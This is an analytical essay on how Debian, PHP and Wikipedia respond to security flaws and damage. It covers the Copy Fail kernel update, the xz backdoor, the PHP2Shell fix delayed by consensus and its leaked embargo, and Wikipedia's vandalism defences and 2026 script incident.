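
### The Copy Fail update by the clock

Debian's stable release, trixie, used the 6.12 kernel series. According to Menzel's *copy.fail and backport to LTS 6.12 and earlier* (2026), that series had no fix for the CopyFail vulnerability until 30 April, 19 days after two newer series received one. A member of Debian's security team who posts as "corsac" wrote in a 2026 discussion, *So CopyFail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing*, that the team "discovered the thing like everyone else".

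The same person reported that the corrected kernel, version 6.12.85, was tagged at 11:16 UTC on 30 April and that Debian sent its advisory at 20:05 UTC. But 11:16 is almost certainly local time in central Europe, two hours ahead of UTC, because OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 6.12.85* (2026) dates the release commit to 09:14 UTC and Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Linux 6.12.85*, announced the release at 09:43 UTC. If 20:05 is also local time, Debian sent the advisory at 18:05 UTC.

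| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April, 09:14 | Kroah-Hartman completes kernel 6.12.85 |
| 30 April, 09:43 | Kroah-Hartman announces it |
| 30 April, 11:38 | Timestamp on Debian's package for the stable release |
| 30 April, 18:05 or 20:05 | Debian sends the advisory for the stable release |
| 30 April, 19:12 | Timestamp on Debian's package for the previous release |
| 2 May, 08:40 | Debian sends the advisory for the oldest of the three releases |

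Debian therefore needed between nine and eleven hours to turn the upstream release into an update for its users. Debian's changelog for the package has a timestamp less than two and a half hours after the upstream release, so the decision to act took very little time. Most of the remaining hours were probably spent building the kernel for different kinds of processor, signing it and checking it.

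Debian's upload notice lists Salvatore Bonaccorso as the person who made the change. He also signed the advisory, which Linux Compatible (2026) reproduces. His colleague confirmed that the update was mainly Bonaccorso's work and that he did it as a volunteer. That evening Bonaccorso also prepared the corrected kernel for the previous release, bookworm (Debian, 2026). Ben Hutchings of the long-term support project announced the fix for the older bullseye release about a day and a half after the first advisory, in *Debian alert DLA-4560-1 (kernel)* (Hutchings, 2026).

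Kroah-Hartman thought the response was "not bad for a community-based distro that no one pays for". The security team member doubted that Debian could move much faster, because scripts already did much of the work and people had to do the rest by hand. Another participant suggested building packages automatically from every new stable kernel, so that a person would only need to approve them. This would shorten the building stage, but not the wait for an upstream fix.

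Debian usually makes the smallest possible change, but this time Bonaccorso took in eleven upstream releases at once. He moved the stable release's kernel from version 6.12.74, which Debian had last prepared on 8 March, to 6.12.85. Adopting a finished upstream version saves the work of selecting and adapting a single fix, but making more changes increases the risk of breaking something.

The advisory therefore listed nearly 400 CVE numbers, including the one for Copy Fail, but did not indicate that attackers already had a working exploit for that flaw. The text said only that the flaws might lead to privilege escalation, denial of service or information leaks. Administrators who had heard of Copy Fail elsewhere could find its number in the list, but anyone who relied on the advisory alone had little reason to install this update more urgently than any other.

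### Dependence on a few people

Delegation lets a volunteer like Bonaccorso act within hours, but it also makes Debian's speed depend on whether somebody suitable is available. In 2005 the security team fell behind on updates because of a shortage of people and other problems, according to OSNews' *Debian Fixes Security Problems* (2005). Branden Robinson, then the project leader, announced an inquiry into how Debian released security updates, citing a possible lack of transparency and communication failures. By July, Debian said it had dealt with the concerns.

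The shortage of people was only part of the trouble in 2005, so a larger team might not have prevented it. The episode shows that delegated authority can fail even when nobody disagrees. Other developers may not notice that a small team has fallen behind if the team communicates poorly, and they cannot easily take over work that depends on private reports and special access.

Upstream projects can depend on even fewer people. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression program that most Linux distributions include, largely alone and without pay. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about the project's slow progress and pressed Collin to let someone else help run it. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby.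 Jia Tan gradually gained the power to change the code and publish releases.

In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, which contained a hidden backdoor. On some systems, including Debian, the backdoor could let the attacker run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. Debian accepted the new version into its unstable and testing branches, but never into its stable release.

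Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was running tests on Debian unstable when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and privately warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March. Debian's security team restored an older version of the code the same day, and Freund made the discovery public on 29 March. Henrique said in the talk reported by Brockmeier that the corrected package took about 24 hours to reach the testing branch.

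The attacker spent more than two years gaining Collin's trust, and the backdoor circulated for about a month before anyone noticed it. Deciding to remove it took less than a day. A faster decision procedure would have saved a few hours at most, while having more people read the code might have saved weeks. The few people who had received the private warning also had no reason to defend the new version.

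Debian's update tools normally install a package only if its version number is higher than that of the installed one. To return users to the old code, the team therefore labelled the replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5", which the tools treated as newer than 5.6.1 although it contained the code of 5.4.5.

Choosing how far back to go was harder. Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, argued that Debian should return to a version from before the attacker, Jia Tan, was involved, because 5.4.5 already contained many of Jia Tan's changes. But a much older version would have lacked later bug fixes and functions that other programs needed. The team's quick rollback removed the known danger and left time to debate whether to go back further.

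Debian also had to check whether the backdoor had affected anything else in its archive, since developers may have built other packages on machines with the compromised version. It postponed a point release of the stable version, planned for 6 April, while it investigated. The release came out on 29 June, twelve weeks late, although the investigation may not have caused all of the delay. Less urgent security fixes due in that release were delayed too.

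## How the need for agreement delayed a critical PHP fix

Debian removed the xz backdoor within a day because it could return to an older version. In 2024, a PHP developer noticed a flaw in how the language handles memory, but there was no safe version to return to. The developers needed a new design, could not agree on one, and did not release a fix until 21 October 2026. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays some of them, called the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). It blamed a lack of resources and the security team's practice of deciding by consensus.

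The October release fixed two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. The one from 2024 is CVE-2026-109618. The other, CVE-2026-109619, can leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request. Both score 9.2 out of 10 for severity and can let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

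### The security team and its workload

PHP's security team checks reports about the core of the language and prepares the fixes. Alexandre Daubois, one of its paid members, described it in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) as a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors. The Foundation raises money and hires people, but the team runs independently and decides on each report itself.

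Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs. It also closed 106 reports, about one a day, because they did not describe vulnerabilities, duplicated other reports or could not be reproduced. AI tools have made reports easy to write, and the team still had a backlog. Its members also use AI to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch.

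Only a few people know the deepest parts of PHP well enough to repair them. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, credits three developers with most of the programming for the October fixes. The Foundation pays all three full time, so they could drop their other work. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, handled the communication.

### A flaw with no cheap repair

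PHP limits how much memory a website request may use, by default to 128 MB. When a request went over the limit, PHP stopped its work immediately and jumped to the clean-up code that ends the request. That code treated any half-built internal data still in memory as complete.

An attacker who could choose the moment of the jump could use the resulting corruption to take control. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes one method, which is to send a form upload with a huge number of headers that use up memory in a predictable way. In the most exposed setup, PHP reads the upload before any of the website's own code runs, so that code cannot block the attack.

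Nobody had worked this out in 2024. A developer under contract to the Foundation found the first signs of the problem while fixing a different one, which the security company Quarkslab had reported in PHP's first external audit in years. The developers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit the flaw, but they found no concrete way to do so, and other problems had clear consequences.

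The team nevertheless designed several fixes, so Greig's statement that officials took no action in 2024 is too strong. Each design had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing PHP programs, and others would have given attackers a new way to overload a server (denial of service). Still others would have required changes to many extensions, add-on modules that people outside the project write and maintain, and coordinating all those people seemed impossible.

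According to the Foundation, the team struggled to choose a fix and feared the consequences of shipping the wrong one. Work stalled and restarted repeatedly over months.

A team can get stuck like this even if every member wants the flaw fixed. Suppose five developers are considering three fixes. Two of them cannot accept the fix that breaks existing programs, two others cannot accept the one that allows denial of service, and the fifth objects to changing the extensions. Each fix has the support of at least three developers and could win a majority vote, but each also faces a serious objection, so a team that requires consensus adopts none of them and the flaw remains.

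### From the August report to the release

In 2026 the Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme under which the security company Calif began to audit PHP on 30 July. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to run code on PHP servers remotely, with the same root cause as the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. From that day, the fix was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. The security company Wiz reported another method of attack on 24 August.

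The table combines the Foundation's dates with those in Daubois's account of the rumours.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | – | 0 |
| 27 August | The security advisory is opened | 16 | 16 |
| 25 September | A developer proposes the fix | 29 | 45 |
| 18 October | The fix reaches its final form | 23 | 68 |
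| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak | 2 | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix at 14:00 UTC | 1 | 71 |

The period before Calif's report was far longer. Even if the developer noticed the flaw on the last day of 2024, 588 days passed before the report. The 71 days after the report are therefore at most 11% of the time that somebody at PHP knew of the problem.

The team must have settled on a basic design by 25 September, because a developer proposed the code that day. Deciding therefore took at most 45 days from the August report, and probably much less, since somebody also had to write the code in that time. The next 23 days presumably went into reviewing and correcting it.

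Kernel developers fixed Copy Fail nine days after it was reported, but they only had to simplify one part of the cryptographic code. The PHP fix changed 390 files. Under the old design, any request for memory could abruptly end the function that made it. To be safe, programmers would have had to keep their data consistent at every such request. According to Daubois, the fix was so large because nobody could do this in every function. Dusch told Barnes that the team had to correct every place where the pattern occurred, because missing one would have required another release.

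The new design turns the memory limit into a soft limit. When a request exceeds it, PHP records the error, lets the current function finish, and stops the request at the next safe point. A second, hard limit, normally twice the first, shuts the process down immediately. Without the hard limit, an attacker could presumably keep using memory after passing the soft one, so the design looks like a compromise between the team's earlier objections.

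Most users get PHP from a distribution or a hosting company, so the team gave these suppliers the fix in advance. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team did not know, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared firewall rules to protect sites that would be slow to update. The team also backported the fix to versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which it no longer supports (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026).

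### How far consensus was to blame

The best evidence against consensus is that the team had several possible fixes and chose none. Adding programmers would not have settled whether breaking programs was worse than risking denial of service. Choosing a fix meant accepting one of these drawbacks for all PHP users, and under consensus no one had the authority to do that.

But the same team settled on a design within 45 days of learning that the flaw was exploitable. It is unclear whether the team had begun to decide by majority by then. If it was still working by consensus, urgency was enough to produce agreement. The Foundation had also added security staff between May and July, which may have helped speed up the decision.

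The shortage of experts alone could have caused a long delay. If the three developers whom Barnes credits all worked on the problem for the full 68 days, they put in about 200 days of work. A single developer with one day a week to spare would have needed almost four years. This crude estimate is probably too high because part of the 68 days went into deciding. Still, a vote in early 2025 would not have produced a finished fix by itself.

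It was also reasonable in 2024 to give other flaws priority. Attackers never use most flaws, and the team knew of no way to exploit this one, while others had a clear impact. That judgement became harder to defend as AI tools improved. Calif's audit produced a working attack in under two weeks. In October the software company Chainguard found the flaw in one night by telling an AI model to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, although a researcher had already told the company that something was coming.

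PHP's developers had such tools too. Earlier in 2026 they scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then the leading model for security work. It is unclear whether anyone used it to re-examine the 2024 problem. Doing so would have been an easy way to test the assumption behind the delay.

The Foundation's explanation deserves some caution because it appears in a post that also asks companies for money, which gives the Foundation a reason to stress the lack of resources. The Foundation is also criticizing the consensus process of a team it does not run. On the other hand, it made the embarrassing admission that its own contractor had found the problem two years earlier. The post gives no dates for the stalls, so readers cannot tell how much of the 588 days the team spent arguing rather than doing other work.

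The evidence suggests that the need for consensus kept the team from choosing a fix, and that nobody forced a decision because there was no known attack. Either factor alone would probably have caused a shorter delay.

### What a single decider could have changed

If PHP had a leader with the authority Torvalds has over the kernel, that person could have picked a design in a day. Had the design been chosen in early 2025, programmers might have finished the fix before Calif began its audit, even working slowly. The fix would have gone out in an ordinary update, and most people who install updates regularly would have had it before August 2026.

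A single decision-maker might also have postponed a difficult repair for a flaw that seemed harmless. But that person could have been asked for the reason and could have set a time to reconsider, such as when better tools for finding exploits appeared. When a discussion ends without agreement, the repair is also postponed, but nobody is responsible for the delay.

The team also had some reason to fear choosing badly. Nearly every request to a PHP website uses the code that contained the flaw, so a bad fix could have broken many sites. Even in 2026, with a working exploit to test the fix against, specialists needed ten weeks of nearly full-time work. One person choosing quickly in 2024, without such an exploit, could well have picked a design that failed.

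### How the embargo failed

PHP planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. The security company watchTowr gave the agreed time as 11 a.m. on the US east coast, or 15:00 UTC. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media with an incorrect severity score of 10.0.

At least one of the people behind the leak seems to have meant no harm. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user did not know about the restrictions. WatchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

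*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no technical details had leaked by that point. At around 20:00 UTC, however, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies were already circulating, and the Foundation believes they helped others develop exploits faster.

The project brought the release forward by a day. It did not publish at once because distributions were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it. After the long indecision over the design, PHP chose a new timetable and released the fix within 23 hours of the start of the leak.

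Chainguard, which sells ready-made software packages for servers, had received the patch in advance. It published packages containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, 6 hours and 19 minutes before the official release. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everybody else was still waiting for it.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that several security companies had confirmed attacks by the evening of 20 October, that much of the information was already public, and that his company had found the flaw with very little effort. He added that coordinated disclosure rules allow an early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that anyone could use the packages, not just Chainguard's customers.

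Adermann replied that nobody had confirmed a working exploit and that the reports were only of people probing servers. He also accused Lorenc of acting without communicating with the PHP team, but Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing servers, so no embargo could survive if probing were reason enough to end it.

Barnes is right that attempted attacks are a weak reason to break an agreement, especially with the release only hours away. Lorenc's point about how easily Chainguard found the flaw is stronger, because it suggests that attackers could have found it too. But that is a better reason not to keep such a flaw secret for ten weeks than to publish six hours early.

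Because the security team worked by consensus, a single objector could hold up a fix. But during the embargo, any one of nearly 100 vendors could in effect release it early for everyone. Adding vendors meant that more users would have an update on the first day, but it also made an early release more likely.

The secrecy left users with poor advice once the news was out. The most widely shared mitigation was to switch off the feature that tracks upload progress, but Daubois pointed out that this helped only against CVE-2026-109619. For the older flaw, the advisory's first recommendation was to remove PHP's memory limit, so that an attacker could no longer trigger the jump at a predictable moment. He did not find this advice in any of the public write-ups he read. If the team had recommended it earlier, they would probably have revealed where the flaw was.

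### Attacks and damage

The first known attempt to use PHP2Shell came on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that log attacks, recorded the attempt, which came from a commercial anonymisation network. Short (2026) reports in *DevOps'ish 332* that nobody knows how the person responsible had obtained the details. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

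*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other companies saw attempts shortly before the patches appeared. The security company OffSeq recorded its first at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the CVE numbers leaked and two hours after Calif's video. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counts only nine source addresses up to 22 October, and the company's simple decoys could not show whether an attack would have succeeded. The timing is consistent with the leak having set off these attempts, but the leak cannot explain the attempt on 17 October, which came before it.

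Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the fix was released. By then, attackers could compare the old and new code, and Amazon's security chief warned that AI makes it easy to turn such a comparison into a working exploit within hours or even minutes.

By 28 October, attackers had hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). In early November, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described a new exploit that "ravages servers", but a headline is weaker evidence than a count of compromised machines.

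The mass break-ins that many had feared did not happen in October. At the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) argued in *PHP had a rough week for security* that coordinated disclosure had worked, because the largest hosts had the fix early and the embargo largely held. He also thought PHP's users had been lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

The precautions also caused disruption. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Opinions still differed in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The modest number of known break-ins gives that view some support, but the precautions and early patches may partly explain why there were so few.

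Many servers will stay exposed for a long time. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, disclosed a version that the project no longer supports. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. A quicker decision by the PHP team would have done little for the owners of those systems, since most of these owners were not installing updates.

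### Changes to keep fixes from stalling

The security team has begun to change its procedures to allow majority decisions, and it now encourages compromises. In the invented example of the five developers, a majority vote would have been enough to adopt a fix. But a majority rule works only if somebody calls the vote, as Debian's abandoned resolution on AI models showed. It also lets members who do not know the memory code well outvote the few who do.

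Other changes began before the August report. In May the Foundation created an Ecosystem Security Team to help sort reports, coordinate responses and make PHP harder to attack. Daubois joined in July to handle security reports and fix the flaws they describe, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to work on strengthening PHP. Dusch's appointment improved communication between the Foundation and the security team, which are separate organisations. The developers have also added OpenAI's Daybreak Red, a restricted AI system for security research, to test whether suspected flaws are exploitable. Such a tool might have revealed the danger of the 2024 flaw much earlier.

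In a statement Greig quotes, the Foundation said that when hard trade-offs stall the fix for a serious flaw, the problem would now reach its leadership "much sooner". The leadership can then pay for more developers or bring in outside experts. It is less clear whether it could also choose between the fixes, because the security team still runs itself.

PHP has already postponed another fix, this time openly. On 23 October, two days after the main release, it published an advisory about another flaw in the upload-progress feature. Dusch considered the flaw minor because an attacker would need very specific conditions. The team told users to switch the feature off and wait for the next regular release. This is apparently the flaw for which SecurityWeek's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) reported a fix due in November. Users had to wait about four weeks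 for the fix, but they knew about the danger, had a mitigation and knew when to expect the fix.

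## How Wikipedia reverts damage and changes its rules

A bad edit to a Wikipedia article is much easier to repair than a bad PHP fix, which could have broken websites all over the world and forced their owners to install another update. Wikipedia's software keeps every earlier version of a page, and almost anyone can restore one in a few seconds. All readers get the article from the same servers, so they see the restored text the next time they load the page. Because building, shipping and installing the repair take almost no time, nearly all of the exposure window is the time it takes someone to notice the damage.

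Editors can therefore act first and discuss later. If someone reverts a good contribution by mistake, the text is still in the page's history and anyone can restore it. By custom, an editor makes a change without asking, anyone who objects reverts it, and the two discuss it on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, the old text usually stays, whereas the PHP team's failure to agree left a flaw unfixed.

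Reverting only works for damage that restoring the text can undo, so it would not help with an open-weight AI model that people had already downloaded.

### The layers of defence

The fastest defences are automatic. Filters check an edit before it appears and can block it if it matches a known pattern, such as a link to a spam site. They are crude but stop some kinds of recurring vandalism. Bots then check the edits that get through. On the English Wikipedia, a volunteer-built program called ClueBot NG estimates how likely each edit is to be vandalism and reverts the most suspicious ones, often within seconds. Some other language editions use Automoderator, a similar tool from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers.

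Next, some volunteers patrol the live list of recent changes, often with programs such as Huggle that help them review and revert edits quickly. Others keep a watchlist of articles they care about and look at each new change. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a research proposal from April 2025, describes this as fast patrolling, done within seconds to minutes. Slow patrolling, which takes days or longer, happens when an editor finds damage while reading or checks the other edits of someone who has already caused trouble.

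None of these people needs permission to revert an edit. Bots do need the community's approval in advance, but an approved bot can then make thousands of reverts without anyone discussing them. The editors have delegated authority to a program, much as Debian delegates it to its security team.

If the damage keeps coming back, an administrator can block the account responsible or protect the page, which limits who may edit it. The English Wikipedia has about a thousand administrators, whom other editors elect. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reports that in early 2026 the Swedish singer Zara Larsson asked her millions of TikTok followers to change the photo in her article, and a barrage of edits followed. Administrators first shut out unregistered and very new editors, then quickly limited editing to people with a longer record, normally at least 30 days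 and 500 edits. Editors held a formal discussion about the photo only after these limits were in place.

### How long vandalism lasts

In *Study of vandalism survival times*, Cobb (2009) measured how quickly these defences work. He picked 100 random articles from the English Wikipedia and searched each one's history backwards for the latest clear case of vandalism. He found one in 25 of the articles and recorded how long the damage had lasted.

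| Time until someone corrected the vandalism | Cases | Running share of the 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 5 | 20% |
| 1 to 9 minutes | 10 | 60% |
| 10 to 59 minutes | 1 | 64% |
| 1 to 24 hours | 4 | 80% |
| More than a day | 3 | 92% |
| Still there when Cobb looked | 2 | 100% |

The 23 corrected cases lasted a median of four minutes. Including the two uncorrected cases raises the median to five. The average for the 23 was more than five days, mostly because one case lasted 106 days. Without that case, the average falls to about 14 hours.

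Cobb thought the average was useless for this kind of data. He found that the times roughly followed a Pareto distribution, in which the share of vandalism still present after a time *t* is proportional to *t*^(−α), and he put α between 0.25 and 0.40. When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so the sample average doesn't settle on a value as the sample grows. The share of vandalism that remains halves each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of between about 6 and 16. If half is left after 4 minutes, a quarter would be left after somewhere between 23 and 64 minutes.

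The long tail probably comes from how editors notice damage. Patrollers can spot an obscenity at a glance, but a false date looks like any other edit. Once it has dropped off the list of recent changes, somebody who knows the subject has to come across it for it to be corrected. Cobb's examples of subtle damage were a misspelt obscure name and a wrong but plausible location. He found one such change from February 2007 that had lasted more than two years.

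Readers who commented on the study in The Signpost pointed out that Cobb had sampled articles when he should have sampled edits. A page vandalised every day counted as much as one vandalised once, although people probably watch the first much more closely. This would make the median too long. The study could also miss an old falsehood if someone had vandalised the same article more recently, which would make long-lasting vandalism look too rare. Cobb also had to recognise the vandalism himself, so the most convincing falsehoods are probably missing. His estimate that 10% of vandalism lasts for months or years is very rough because it is based on only 25 cases.

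In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker tested how much the speed of reverts depended on one bot, ClueBot NG. The bot stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. They treated these breakdowns as natural experiments and compared them with periods when the bot was running. Damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert while the bot was down. Editors reverted a smaller share of them at first, but eventually reverted the rest.

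The layers therefore back each other up, but the human ones are slower. The bot sped up the process by making the easy decisions immediately. The experiment cannot show how many subtle falsehoods remained, because time to revert can be measured only for edits that were reverted.

More recent plans for measuring the defences have a similar gap. The 2025 research proposal would have compared how much work filters, bots and patrollers did on different wikis, but Wikimedia moved it back to a list of ideas within a week. In a plan posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, researchers evaluating Automoderator proposed to count an edit as vandalism only if it came from an account with fewer than 15 edits and less than 48 hours of activity, and another editor reverted it within 12 hours.

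That definition is convenient for measuring a tool that targets obvious damage, but it excludes the slow cases. Applying the 12-hour limit alone to Cobb's sample would remove the five longest-lasting cases and lower the median to two minutes, so Wikipedia would appear to correct falsehoods faster than it did.

### Rules and other decisions that need discussion

Editors take much longer to change their rules than to revert damage. A rule can affect millions of articles, and editors can't settle a disagreement about it by reverting each other's edits. They often use a request for comment, an open discussion that typically runs for about a month. An experienced editor who has not taken part then judges whether there is consensus, weighing the arguments as well as the number of editors on each side.

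Wikipedia's editors took about three years to set rules on AI-written text. They began drafting a policy soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but could not agree to adopt it. In August 2025 they let administrators delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as leftover chatbot phrases or nonexistent references, without the usual week of discussion. In November 2025 they adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch, and in March 2026 they prohibited most AI-written text in articles.

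The wait was less dangerous than it sounds, because editors could already remove false or unsourced text, whether a person or a machine had written it. But they had no quick way to deal with large amounts of it. A bad article takes minutes to generate and much longer to check, so discussing each one for a week would have favoured the people adding them. The narrow deletion rule was probably easier to agree on than a general policy because it covered only obvious cases.

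Editors can stop a plan much faster than they can write a rule. In June 2025, the Foundation announced a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of some articles. Many editors objected, and the Foundation paused the trial the same month. The editors did not need to agree on an alternative, and readers lost no existing feature.

A harder case was archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages. Its owner had used visitors' computers to flood a blog with traffic and had altered some of the stored pages. In a request for comment that closed on 20 February 2026, editors agreed to stop using the site immediately. But Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to it, according to an Ars Technica headline quoted in The Signpost, so removing them was a large job. Until the links were gone, Wikipedia could still send readers to a site that might misuse their computers.

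Editors could not fix this problem with a simple revert. Removing a link also removes a reader's way of checking a source that may no longer exist elsewhere, and replacing hundreds of thousands of links takes a lot of work, so it was reasonable to discuss what to do. But an administrator could probably have limited the problem by blocking new links to the site during the discussion, and the block would have been easy to undo.

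Wikipedia communities can be slow to agree even on a public statement. On 25 February 2026, the Indonesian government ordered internet providers to block the page where editors log in. Editors who were already logged in could keep working, but risked losing access as their sessions expired. The Indonesian Wikipedia community asked the government to lift the block on 9 March, 12 days after the order, following a week of discussion.

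Slowness can also be useful, especially when staff plan something irreversible. In January 2026, Foundation engineers proposed deleting all the notes on a shared writing service that volunteers had used for meetings since 2011. They announced the plan more widely on 10 February, with a deadline of 1 March, which they later moved to 30 April. By 6 March, volunteers had saved many of the notes. If the engineers had kept the first deadline, some of those notes might have been lost.

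### Emergency removal of rights

Someone who steals an administrator's account is more dangerous than an ordinary vandal, because they can delete pages and block the people trying to stop them. On the English Wikipedia, the Arbitration Committee, an elected group of volunteers that rules on serious disputes, can have an administrator's rights removed without a general discussion if three of its members agree and none objects. This emergency procedure is for accounts that appear to be stolen or are rapidly causing harm. The committee can restore the rights later if it was wrong.

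A steward then makes the change. Stewards are volunteers, elected by editors from all the Wikimedia projects, who can remove rights on any wiki. They can also act on their own if waiting would be dangerous. Mistakenly removing someone's rights for a few hours also does little harm, so it makes sense to require only a few people to do it.

The most sensitive power on a wiki is editing the scripts that run in every visitor's browser. Ordinary administrators on the English Wikipedia cannot do this. According to The Signpost, only 15 people there, called interface administrators, had that right in March 2026. Some Foundation employees also have it across many wikis.

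### The script incident of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, one of those employees was reviewing the security of scripts that Wikipedia users had written. The employee used a staff account with extensive rights to load a very large number of them on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers and staff coordinate the projects. Editors traced the edits and described their findings in Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only*. One script had sat unused on the Russian Wikipedia since 2024. Vandals had used its code to attack two other Russian-language wikis in 2023.

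The script copied malicious code into Meta-Wiki's site-wide script page and from there into users' personal script pages. It then edited pages through the accounts of people who loaded it. The code also deleted pages on Meta-Wiki. The news site BleepingComputer, which The Signpost quoted, counted about 3,996 changed pages and 85 accounts with altered scripts.

Editors were the first to report the problem, on a public discussion page, according to *Week in review* (2026), a bulletin from the Australian cybersecurity organisation AUSCERT. Foundation engineers then made all the wikis read-only. In a statement copied into a forum thread by Parkinsond, *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages*, the Foundation said the code had been active for 23 minutes, so noticing the problem, choosing a response and stopping the code all happened within that time.

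The table combines an editor's report on the task tracker with times from Pingoru's *Wikimedia Outage History* (2026), a copy of the Foundation's status log.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March, 15:32 | An editor can no longer edit |
| 5 March, 15:36 | The Foundation announces that it is investigating |
| 5 March, 16:11 | It announces that it has identified the problem |
| 5 March, 17:09 | Editing is possible again, but some functions stay off |
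| 6 March, 00:05 | Most user scripts work again |

These times mean the lockdown lasted at least 97 minutes. The log fits the Foundation's figure of about two hours, which Wikimedia (2026) repeated in its weekly technical news, better than The Signpost's figure of about an hour, from 16:00 to 17:00.

Page histories made the cleanup fairly easy. Staff restored the affected pages without returning the whole database to an earlier state, so nobody lost any edits. But restoring pages cannot undo everything such a script might do. This one also tried to load more code from an outside address that no longer existed. The Signpost pointed out that the address could once have hosted code that stole visitors' banking details. The Foundation had no reason to believe that personal information had leaked.

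Staff had also switched off user and site scripts on every wiki, and many editors thought this went too far. They argued that the damage was confined to Meta-Wiki and that people on other wikis needed their scripts to work. Another editor answered that if the code had reached a steward's account, it could in theory have spread to every wiki.

The objectors were right about where the damage was, but the engineers could not be sure of that on the day. The employee had loaded many other scripts, and one participant in the discussion suggested that some of them might have installed code that kept running after its removal. Another replied that such code would last no more than 24 hours and was very unlikely to be there. With that question still open, it was worth going without scripts for a few hours to rule out a much larger attack.

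The Foundation also imposed new restrictions without first seeking consensus. Site scripts came back before personal ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026). When personal scripts returned, the only outside sites they could load material from were approved ones. This broke some volunteers' tools, including two popular ones for music editors. Staff asked the tools' owners to request additions to the approved list, and promised to consult the community while developing further protections.

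Paid staff with central control responded quickly, but a paid employee with the same kind of control had set off the malicious code. The Signpost could not tell why the test was run on the live site with such a powerful account. A participant in the forum thread suggested requiring several people to approve changes to these scripts, because a change takes effect as soon as someone saves it. Such a rule would waste time on ordinary articles, but a site-wide script can do harm in every visitor's browser before anyone reverts it, so a second reviewer would be worth the delay.

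### The shutdown of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP released a critical fix for flaws that directly threatened Wikipedia, whose software runs on PHP. The Foundation took several supporting systems offline before harm occurred and kept them offline until it could patch them safely, as 阿利恩 Alion (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, citing the BBC. Some readers could not reach parts of Wikipedia that day.

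More than 3,000 people in the United States reported problems with Wikipedia, but the Wikimedia Foundation did not confirm that its security work was the cause, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). The Foundation marked the main maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, ten and a half hours after PHP published the fix.

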